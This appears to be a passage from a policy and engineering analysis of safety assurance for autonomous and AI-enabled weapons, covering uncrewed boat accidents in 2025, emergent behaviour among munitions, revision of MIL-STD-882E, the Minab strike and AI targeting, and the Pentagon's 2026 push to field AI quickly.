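AISI measures the trend by how long human experts would take to do the security tasks that models can complete alone. In February 2026 it estimated that this time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The time would grow nearly sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the older one.

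Safeguards on the leading models may delay misuse, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

Attacks outside the laboratory have been less inventive so far. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the danger comes from vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long"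 that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. The 19 uncorrected weaknesses in the 2018 review were of this kind, tolerable only as long as few opponents had the time and skill to use them.

### Risk assessments accepted years ago

Suppose an official accepted the risk of the example munition in 2021. The analysts believed that only a large, specialised team could carry out the intrusion that defeats both safeguards, so they gave it a probability of one in ten million. Including accidental failures, the probability of an unwanted release was 1.1 in a million, and the risk was Serious. By the end of 2026, a small group with a capable model can do the same work, so the analysts would raise their estimate to one mission in 1,000. The risk is then High, even though the munition's hardware and software are unchanged.

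The hazard record would still contain the 2021 rating. MIL-STD-882E does require programmes to manage risk throughout a weapon's life, and lists changes to consider, such as new hardware, software, users, missions and mishap data. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention opponents' capabilities. The release of a new AI model therefore probably won't trigger a review, even though replacing a connector probably will.

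The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. For a weapon, that would mean attacking the fielded version again with current tools and reopening the hazard analysis if a safeguard fails. In 2018, GAO found that the Pentagon had no permanent process for periodically testing the cybersecurity of fielded weapons. DOT&E now recommends collecting cyber data while weapons are in service, but it needs more red teams and more people who understand AI-based attack and defence.

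Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and Horne said software companies are already fixing them faster than ever. Weapons will benefit more slowly, because engineers have to test each patch for safety and some deployed weapons receive updates only when they return to particular places. A munition may also sit in a warehouse for years with its original software.

Assessments that depend on physical limits stay valid longer than those that depend on an opponent's lack of skill. If a munition carries only enough fuel to fly 10 kilometres and the nearest town is 30 kilometres away, no intrusion can make it reach the town. That assessment stays valid as long as the army launches the munition from the same place and nobody fits a larger fuel tank.

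## Collisions and emergent behaviour among uncrewed vehicles

In July 2025, one uncrewed boat ran into another during a US Navy test off California. A month earlier, an uncrewed boat had capsized the boat towing it, and in May a launch of 30 boats had ended with vessels stopped in the water. The publicly reported causes are software faults, operators' mistakes, and behaviour that was reasonable for one boat but dangerous near another. They do not include an attack.

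### The Navy's trials in 2025

A Wall Street Journal article of 27 November 2025, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes a failed launch of uncrewed boats during a Navy exercise. The boats, which used Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril, rejected their inputs and automatically idled, making them a potential hazard to other vessels. Towing them to shore took military personnel until nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied, as Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, that the cause was a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. The company also said that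 large trials are the right place for problems to surface because they join systems built on different assumptions, which is a fair defence as long as nearby boats are safe.

On 23 June, an uncrewed boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of a marina. Naval Information Warfare Systems Command gave the only official account, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A preliminary investigation indicated that an "inadvertent command" had started the uncrewed boat's engine, and it accelerated past the support boat. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. Naval Information Warfare Systems Command did not say whether the inadvertent command came from a person or a malfunction.

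Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), attributes the capsizing of a towboat by an uncrewed boat to an operator's mistake. The operator, who was on the dock, accidentally sent a message that released the lock on the uncrewed boat's autonomy software, made by L3Harris. The software somehow came on, and one of its rules was to stay 80 metres from every other object. The boat sped away while still tied to the towboat, then swerved back and forth in front of it until the towboat capsized. The captain had no means of taking control. The uncrewed boat then turned back towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered between it and the man in the water. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

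Reuters revealed the July collision on 20 August 2025. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) said it was apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. One anonymous source told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software, caused both the June and July accidents. The Navy and both makers declined to comment.

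| Event | Software fault | Operator error | Interaction between vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: boats stop | Yes, according to Anduril | None reported | Stopped boats endanger others |
| June: towboat capsizes | Alleged by Reuters' source | Mistaken message from the dock, according to Manson | Boat tries to keep its distance while under tow |
| July: boats collide | A glitch accompanied the stall | Alleged by Reuters' source, without details | Moving boat fails to avoid a stationary one, for unknown reasons |

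An engineer analysing one boat would probably list idling and keeping 80 metres away as safety measures. Idling is a sensible response to confusing inputs unless something is about to hit the boat. Keeping 80 metres away is sensible in open water but impossible for a boat on a short tow rope. The trials are evidence about coordination, not attacks. According to Manson, the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

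### Three kinds of emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour, like safety in Leveson's account, comes from how the parts interact, not from any single part. It can be useful, as when drones hold a formation without a leader. It can also be predictable, since an engineer who compares two rules may see at once that they conflict. But the conflict may be missed because no one has seen both rules.

Emergent behaviour can arise among units of one group, such as munitions of the same type sharing a mission area. Their maker has all the code and can test them together. It can also arise between different systems on the same side, such as boats from Saronic and BlackSea, or Patriot and the Tornado's identification equipment. The two makers could share designs and test together, but someone has to arrange it. It can also arise between opposing systems that react to each other, where neither side can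 examine the other's software.

The boats in the July collision were different systems on the same side, but the collision may not have been emergent. If the moving boat's sensors missed the stalled boat, testing the moving boat alone could have revealed the problem. If the moving boat's software relied on every other boat reporting its position or continuing to move, the collision came from a mismatch between the two designs.

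### Two munitions and one tank

Suppose two of the example munitions, A and B, circle over an area with two enemy tanks. Both follow the same rules:

1. On seeing a tank that no other munition has claimed, claim it by radio and dive.
2. If another munition has already claimed the tank, look for a different one.

A claim takes half a second to arrive. Suppose both munitions spot the same tank, each at a random moment within the same 20 seconds. If the sightings are less than half a second apart, neither munition hears the other's claim in time:

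P(both dive) = 1 − (19.5/20)² ≈ 5%

In about one in 20 shared sightings, both munitions head for the same tank. They may collide, and the other tank can keep firing on friendly troops.

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst would examine each munition's camera, radio and flight computer. Here, all of them worked, and the radio delivered its message within the half-second that its specification allows. The analyst could add a row for "claim arrives late", but this claim met the specification. The conflict arose between the two munitions, and the worksheet has no row for interactions between munitions.

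An engineer might add a rule that a munition must pull out if it hears another claim during its dive. Both claims then arrive, both munitions pull out, and the tank escapes. A better rule gives the target to the munition with the lower serial number. That works as long as the messages get through and both munitions use the same rule. But suppose B comes from a second maker, whose software gives the target to whichever munition claimed it first:

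| | A claimed first | B claimed first |
|---|---|---|
| A has the lower number | A attacks, B withdraws | Both attack |
| A has the higher number | Both withdraw | B attacks, A withdraws |

Two of the four cases result in failure. Each maker could fly its own munitions together thousands of times without seeing either failure. An analyst using STPA could find both failures by asking when "engage" is unsafe, but only if the control diagram includes both munitions and the messages between them.

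### Counting the combinations

One remedy is to list every combination of modes the vehicles can be in. For example, a group might have ten munitions, each of which can be searching, tracking, diving, returning to its circle, or flying without a radio link.

Modes examined one munition at a time = 10 × 5 = 50

Pairs of munitions = (10 × 9)/2 = 45

Combinations of modes within pairs = 45 × 25 = 1,125

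Joint modes of the whole group = 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

A team could work through 1,125 cases and would find the conflict over the tank among them, but it would miss a chain in which vehicle A swerves to avoid B and enters the path of C. An analyst who spent one minute on each joint mode would need more than 18 years without a break to cover them all. The number of joint modes also leaves out position, speed and order. If order is included, one joint mode can follow another in about 95 trillion ways.

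If the munitions are identical and only the number in each mode matters, the total falls to 1,001. This shortcut works for questions such as whether enough munitions are still searching, but not for collisions, because two diving munitions endanger each other only if they are close together.

### Searching for a failure in simulation

Engineers can have a computer look for the dangerous cases instead of listing them all. They first state a safety property precisely, for example that two boats must always stay at least 20 metres apart. For each simulated run, the program then calculates a margin:

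margin = smallest distance during the run − 20 metres

A negative margin means the run broke the property. Suppose the first run has a margin of 30 metres, and a slightly stronger current reduces it to 12. The program strengthens the current again, or changes the boats' starting positions, and continues in whichever direction reduces the margin. This can find a rare failure much sooner than random trials, because even a safe run helps the program choose the next one. Engineers call the search falsification, since its purpose is to prove the safety claim false.

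Simulation speed matters because a search may need thousands of runs. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) describes a test based on a known control flaw in drones that use PX4, a widely used flight control program. A full simulation took more than 24 seconds to reach the faulty condition once. The researchers built a simplified model with only the behaviour relevant to the property being tested, and each run took less than half a second. At those speeds, simulating each of 9,765,625 joint modes of ten vehicles once would take about seven years with the full model and eight weeks with the simplified one, assuming that ten vehicles take no longer to simulate than one.

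A model reduced to the behaviour behind one property cannot reveal a different hazard, so engineers have to identify the hazard before they simplify the model. The test also started from a flaw that others had already reported, so it shows that the method is fast but gives less evidence of how well it would find a new flaw.

Automated searches have also found failures in groups of drones. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) tested two programs that search for simulated missions in which a false satellite position for one drone indirectly causes a collision in the group. Both were tried on two popular swarm-control algorithms. The first program found such weaknesses in 48.8% of cases on average. The second found them in 60.2% of cases for one algorithm and 86.5% for the other. Both programs succeeded more often with larger groups and larger position errors.

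These results show a weakness in part-by-part analysis. An FMEA row for a satellite receiver would normally trace the effects of a false position to the drone carrying that receiver. In a swarm, neighbours steer partly by that drone's position, so the collision may involve drones whose own receivers are working properly. The percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not the chance of a collision on an ordinary flight. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the mission is safe, because, like the simulated driving tests, it covers only the conditions that programmers included.

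### Systems that reconfigure themselves

Some vehicles change their own settings while operating, so even a complete list of modes may not stay complete. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) adapted STPA for such machines. They divide each machine into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes how the managed system does it. Most earlier methods were designed to find hazards in the managed system, on the assumption that the managing system would make its changes correctly.

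The method adds a step in which analysts classify each kind of change. Some changes do not affect safety. Others come from a fixed list that engineers have shown to be safe in every condition, or from a list whose options are safe only in certain conditions. Changes that the system generates itself during operation are the hardest to analyse, because nobody can approve them in advance. The system has to check each of these changes as it makes it, and analysts must ask what happens if that check is late or uses the wrong information.

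Diemert and Weber tried the method on published descriptions of three systems:

| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless sensor network | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Uncrewed underwater vehicle | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario for the underwater vehicle, a sensor slows down and correctly reports the change. The managing system has an inaccurate model of how speed affects the sensor, so it sets the speed too high and the vehicle records bad measurements. In a weapon, bad measurements could produce a wrong target position. An FMEA of the sensor alone would miss this fault, which lies in the managing system's adjustment to the slowdown.

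The researchers showed that analysts can apply the method, but did not test whether different analysts would get the same results or whether it finds more than ordinary STPA. They also wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe action because there were too many possible combinations. Classifying the changes still helps an army identify which ones it can examine before launch.

### Eight drones outdoors

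*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) presents a method in which drones check for collisions during flight. Each drone repeatedly calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next few seconds, given its speed and the error in its satellite position, and broadcasts the box to the others. If a drone finds that another's box overlaps its own, it takes avoiding action.

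In one dimension, suppose drone A is at 0 metres and drone B at 40 metres. They fly towards each other at 5 metres per second, and each position may be wrong by 2 metres. Over four seconds:

A could be anywhere from −2 to 22 metres

B could be anywhere from 18 to 42 metres

The ranges overlap between 18 and 22 metres, so both drones react. Neither needs information about the other's mode or current rule. This avoids the problem of the 9,765,625 joint modes, because the drones check only the situation they are in.

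The researchers made 140 individual drone flights outdoors, including six in which all eight drones flew as a swarm. A complete check looked four seconds ahead and took about half a second on average, most of it spent on broadcasting, which took between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. The original program was too slow for the drones' small computers, and their radios made central control too unreliable. A drone with too little time to calculate produced boxes larger than necessary, so it could falsely predict a collision.

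The eight drones flew as a swarm six times without colliding. By the same reasoning as for the munition's trials, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 39% per flight. Phillips and colleagues mainly measured timing and communication, which few others have done outdoors. In their survey of 330 papers on swarms, 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% used more than three aircraft.

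The check suits collisions because a collision involves two drones at a time. It would not show that eight munitions had all chosen the same tank and left another untargeted. It also depends on every vehicle broadcasting accurate information and on the messages arriving, so it will not work with enemy drones.

### Opposing systems and the flash crash

Opposing uncrewed vehicles have begun to fight each other. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that one drone boat destroyed another with a machine gun. But Reuters reported that Ukraine's drone boats were primarily remote-controlled in 2025, so the claim is not good evidence of how two autonomous systems would react to each other. Analysts often look to financial markets for such evidence. In the 2016 report on operational risk, Scharre used the stock market "flash crash"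 of 6 May 2010 to warn that opposing weapons might escalate before people could intervene.

On 6 May 2010, an investor's automated program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a US share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US market regulators' joint report, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes.

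The same kind of loop could occur between two fleets. Suppose Blue and Red each have 20 drone boats and patrol opposite sides of a line at sea. Each fleet's software tries to keep one more boat at the line than the other side has, and takes 20 seconds to respond. A Blue boat stalls and drifts to the line. Red sends two boats, Blue increases its total to three, and Red increases its total to four. In less than seven minutes all 40 boats are at the line, although both rules are defensive and nobody ordered an escalation.

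Blue's engineers might well have missed this loop in testing. If their simulated Red fleet always keeps two boats at the line, Blue sends three and the exchange stops. To find the loop, they would need Red's actual rule or a good guess at it, and Red can change the rule at any time. A search program could try thousands of possible Red rules and identify the dangerous ones, but it could not determine which rule Red uses.

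Financial markets have safeguards that opposing militaries lack. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds during the crash, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. All traders had to follow the exchanges' rules, and investigators could examine records from every side. Even so, the regulators took nearly five months to publish their report, and researchers still disagree about how much the large sale, the high-frequency traders and one trader's deceptive orders each contributed. If two navies investigated a clash, each would have only its own records and good reasons to keep them secret.

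In other respects the comparison with trading programs exaggerates the danger. Trading programs can exchange the same contracts thousands of times in seconds, whereas boats take minutes to cross distances that matter and run out of fuel and ammunition. A commander may have time to call the boats back if the radio link works. Rival navies also share some rules in peacetime. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their ships should behave near each other, and international collision regulations apply to everyone at sea. Those rules were meant for crews who could judge one another's intentions, but programmers can write some of them, such as which vessel gives way, into software.

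Blue can also limit its own part in the loop without knowing Red's software. If Blue can have no more than five boats at the line without a commander's order, Red sends a sixth after 100 seconds and the exchange stops. But this leaves Blue with five boats against six, and an opponent who learns the limit can plan around it.

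## Revising the US safety standard while weapons are fielded faster

In January 2021 Air Force Materiel Command, which maintains MIL-STD-882E, drafted a replacement, version F. According to the cover letter, which Green quotes, analysts had long assumed that software was deterministic, this assumption no longer held, and version E's guidance on machine learning and AI was "woefully lacking". Almost six years later, version E still appears to be in force. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has set a target of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their release.

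### From version E to version F

The 2021 draft brought machine learning into the process for assuring software and set some safety tasks for contractors. But its tables for ranking AI functions were unfinished, so an engineer could not have used the draft to work out how much analysis a neural network needs.

In February 2021 the Pentagon's standards officials decided to set up a joint working group of the armed services and the Missile Defense Agency, and approved its charter that September. Before finishing the draft, the group had to find out whether a civilian standard could replace the military one, because federal policy tells agencies to use civilian standards where practical. According to Hales, it found 31 candidates in 2022 and agreed on ten features that a replacement must have. Only one document, from SAE International, merited a full evaluation, and the group rejected it that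 December. Among other faults, the SAE document had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require an official to approve a risk before a programme exposed people to it.

In March 2023 the council that oversees military standards also asked for a formal enquiry to standards bodies about writing or adapting a standard, and for a list of the gaps in version E. The group began the list at the end of May and expected to need two or three months. By October 2024 it had counted 62 gaps and scheduled six meetings to discuss them, according to a Pentagon briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*. The enquiry had still not gone out. The briefing doesn't list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern machine learning. Green's slides from 2023 mention several possible additions for AI, including level-of-rigor tasks and a machine learning handbook.

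Under the October 2024 plan, the Air Force would publish the changes in stages, first as version F and later as version G. Staging makes sense because urgent changes would not have to wait for agreement on all 62 gaps. But the plan depended on the group recommending a revision and the council approving it, and the briefing included no dates.

The Air Force does not appear to have published version F, although a recent release is possible. A commercial catalogue lists the Air Force's September 2023 amendment as the current edition. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, also refers to version E. Earlier versions appeared roughly seven to twelve years apart, and version E is more than 14 years old.

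Slow revision is reasonable because the standard can bind contractors on every kind of military system, and a badly written rule for AI could stay in force for a decade. But programmes cannot wait for version F, so the services are adapting version E separately, as the Navy did with its tasks for learned functions and the Army did with STPA.

### Civilian harm as a hazard

The working group has completed one change, the amendment of 27 September 2023, and did so quickly. In August 2022, the defense secretary had approved a plan to reduce civilian harm that required an update to the standard by the end of September 2023. The Air Force had proposed wording by June 2023, collected comments in July and published the amendment three days before the deadline.

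The amendment defines civilian harm as death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, resulting from military operations during hostilities. It also adds civilian harm to the examples of requirements that engineers must identify and pass on to subcontractors. Hales lists no changes to the definition of a mishap, the severity categories or the hazard analysis tasks, so engineers have no new method for identifying civilian harm.

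The two definitions do not match well because a mishap is an unintended event, while civilian harm also includes deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted.

| Event | Weapon works as designed? | Mishap? | Civilian harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition's arming switch and flight computer both fail, and it dives on a farmer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Munition hits a tank and kills a farmer whom the commander knew might be nearby | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
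| Missile hits the building that officers chose, which is no longer a military site | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

In the last row, officers intended the explosion but not the civilian deaths. Directive 3000.09's term "unintended engagement" does not clearly cover this case, because the officers meant to hit that building but were wrong about what it was.

Counting all civilian harm as mishaps would create a different problem. If one attack in 20 near a road kills a bystander even when the munition finds the right tank, the matrix rates that risk as High. Munitions with excellent and poor vehicle finders would then get the same rating, and the matrix would no longer help engineers compare them. The official who accepts risk during development also does not know where a commander will use the weapon. Under the law of war, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive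 compared with the military advantage of a particular attack, so nobody can make that judgement once for a whole type of munition.

Designers can reduce harm without deciding whether it counts as a mishap. For example, a smaller warhead kills fewer bystanders whether or not the munition selected the right target.

### The Minab strike

A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the war that began on 28 February 2026. The strike resembles what the last row of the table describes. Press reports citing US officials attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

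The AI was the Maven Smart System, a tool made by the American company Palantir to help staff find and rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used it with Anthropic's Claude model to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

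Without the findings, nobody outside the government can say how much the software contributed, but the reported causes are still useful for testing the standard. Suppose a database listed the school as a military building, officers approved it as a target, and a missile flew accurately to the coordinates. A fault tree for the missile would contain no failure to explain the deaths. An analyst using STPA would treat the database as part of the officers' process model, which no longer matched reality, and the warnings as feedback that did not change it. The analysis would have to include the people who update the database and those who receive warnings, and neither group is part of the missile programme.

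The standard's software categories also fit such a system badly. No missile is launched until someone acts on a list of suggested targets, so the list could fall into category 4, which covers software that causes no mishap if the operator does nothing. With a Catastrophic severity, that category gives a criticality index of 3, which would not require engineers to analyse the detailed design or the code. The category makes sense for a display that helps an operator avoid an accident, but the danger of a target list comes from the operator acting on it. Whether anyone rated Maven this way is not public.

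Speed makes each kind of error more harmful. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Checking each for 20 minutes would take 333 hours, or 14 analysts working around the clock. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes over 38 days. If one target record in 1,000 were dangerously out of date and nobody noticed, about 13 strikes would hit the wrong places. The error rate is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies whether a person or a program made the list.

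In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Patriot and Gettysburg cases, in which people approved every shot, support this claim.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the example munition would need the Pentagon's special review for autonomous weapons. Senior officials conduct this review before formal development begins and again before fielding. Maven would not need it, because people approve the targets it suggests.

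Before fielding a weapon, officials must confirm that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. The programme also needs realistic tests, protection against tampering and cyberattack, suitable training, controls that operators understand, and a legal review.

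Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and certain defences that an operator supervises, such as systems that protect a crewed ship from a mass missile attack. The deputy defense secretary can also waive that review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

The munition can meet the time and area limits fairly easily, but the safety requirement is harder to meet. The directive relies on MIL-STD-882E for system safety, so the senior officials would receive an analysis done under a standard that has no guidance on neural networks. They could ask for more, such as separate error rates for buses, but the standard would not prompt them to.

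In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear from public documents whether the Pentagon met the 3 September 2026 deadline. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could "radically" change the American approach to warfare with AI. An annual review could equally help safety, since technology and opponents change much faster than the standard does. Congress may also add requirements. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

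### The push for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding (Department of War, 2026). It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them.

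A programme must follow MIL-STD-882E when a contract or Pentagon policy requires it, but the standard is not a law, so the board could apparently waive it. It is less clear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09, which a deputy secretary signed. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or record the risk each one leaves. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, an official who fields software without the required analysis must at least formally accept the risk.

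The 30-day target applies to the most advanced commercial models, so it would not normally cover a small network that recognises vehicles. But one of the strategy's seven leading projects will use AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, so a new model could influence which targets a weapon receives.

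Thirty days also leave little time for testing. At 100 independent, realistic trials a day, testers could complete 3,000. Even if no errors occurred, the matrix would still give a Serious rating to an error that could kill. The next model would need its own trials.

The strategy sets measures for deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but none for mishaps. Programme leaders who report these figures every month will have a reason to improve them. A hazard found early does not appear in the figures, except perhaps as a delay.

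The June memorandum is more balanced. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Companies must not be able to materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help analysts know which version they are examining. The memorandum also calls for standard AI testing methods by early October and, if Congress funds it, an AI test range. It does not mention hazard analysis. It defines reliability as performing as required, "without failure, under given conditions", which is close to the old assumptions that mishaps come from failures and that the environment is known.

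The pace has not slowed since. A November memo is meant to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Another memo set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command two months after Hegseth proposed it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

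### Fewer people to do the testing

In May 2025 Hegseth limited DOT&E, the operational testing office, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions that year, about 10% of the total. GAO found the department had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. No published figure shows how many of those positions were in the services' test organisations, which do most weapon tests.

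A smaller staff can do more with better methods, but the Pentagon's methods also need work. GAO reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully reflect successful companies' practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that the department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. Early testing could make programmes faster and safer, because engineers can add missing buses to a training set much more cheaply before 10,000 munitions are built.

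### The survey of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October, gives a rare view of individual projects. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Not all were weapons, as the projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. GAO compared them with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which were set out in a 2021 memo and cover matters such as oversight, testing and trained staff.

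| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Did the project's requirements align with the tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Would someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The four offices that found no risks may be a greater concern than those that found some, because an office that has identified risks has done part of a hazard analysis. The four may have had harmless projects, been at an early stage, or not looked. The answers on monitoring are more troubling, because monitoring is the main way to find out when a system or its surroundings no longer match the analysis.

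The survey is too small to represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. GAO did not choose the ten at random, and it warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%.

According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the auditors also asked their questions between June and August 2025, so the answers cannot show what the January strategy changed. All ten offices had taken at least one step towards better governance. But the council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four offices thought collaboration could have helped them with problems during that time.

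The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they are part of a memo, not a department instruction. The division that helps projects apply them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and clarify the council's role, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

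### Delay as a risk

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers such as testing and contracting were now "operational risks". Delay can also lead to deaths. One hazard in the STPA example was leaving an enemy tank free to attack friendly troops, and a munition still awaiting approval cannot stop any tanks. The Pentagon's record also supports the case for moving faster. According to Military.com, GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years in a similar group in 2019.

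Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to go, but argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators will see it fail unexpectedly, stop trusting it and find ways around it. They also warn that operators will trust fluent and precise recommendations too much. The same crew could plausibly make both errors at different times, because both come from not knowing when the system is reliable. The department made a similar case in its own 2022 plan for responsible AI, treating trust as a way to overcome hesitation and speed up adoption.

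Kane and Chaudhry offer little direct evidence that American units have bypassed AI systems for this reason. They note that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the strategy's first demonstrations, but the cause is not public. They also write that the June memorandum requires new models within a month, but its public text contains no such requirement. They criticise the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance, although it makes the defense secretary and intelligence chiefs responsible for the new testing methods.

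Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many lives the weapon would save during that time and how many the extra testing would save. Suppose the example munition would save four soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would let engineers reduce wrong dives to one in 10,000 missions. Each wrong dive kills three people, and the army plans 10,000 missions.

Soldiers lost through delay = 6 × 4 = 24

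Lives saved if the untested rate is 1 in 1,000 = (10 − 1) × 3 = 27

Lives saved if the untested rate is 1 in 5,000 = (2 − 1) × 3 = 3

In the first case the delay prevents slightly more deaths than it causes, but in the second it causes eight times as many as it prevents. The army cannot tell which case applies without some testing. It could start with a few weeks of trials on the most dangerous errors, such as mistaking a bus for a target, and then decide whether to continue. It could also field the munition early only in areas without civilian traffic, and widen its use as results come in.

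## What a supplement must cover, and how existing proposals measure up

An army that fields a weapon in stages has to decide what evidence would justify each wider use, and component failure rates are not enough for a munition that chooses its targets with a neural network. The cases so far suggest that a supplement to MIL-STD-882E would have to cover seven things. Each needs a test that a programme can fail, because otherwise managers could claim to have considered all seven without finding a single hazard.

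| Requirement | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour without failure | For every command that can start or continue an attack, a list of situations in which it is dangerous although all the equipment works |
| Learned functions | Error counts for each kind of object whose mislabelling could kill, from data the developers never used |
| Conditions outside the training data | The weapon detects that it has left the conditions it was tested for, and stops attacking in time |
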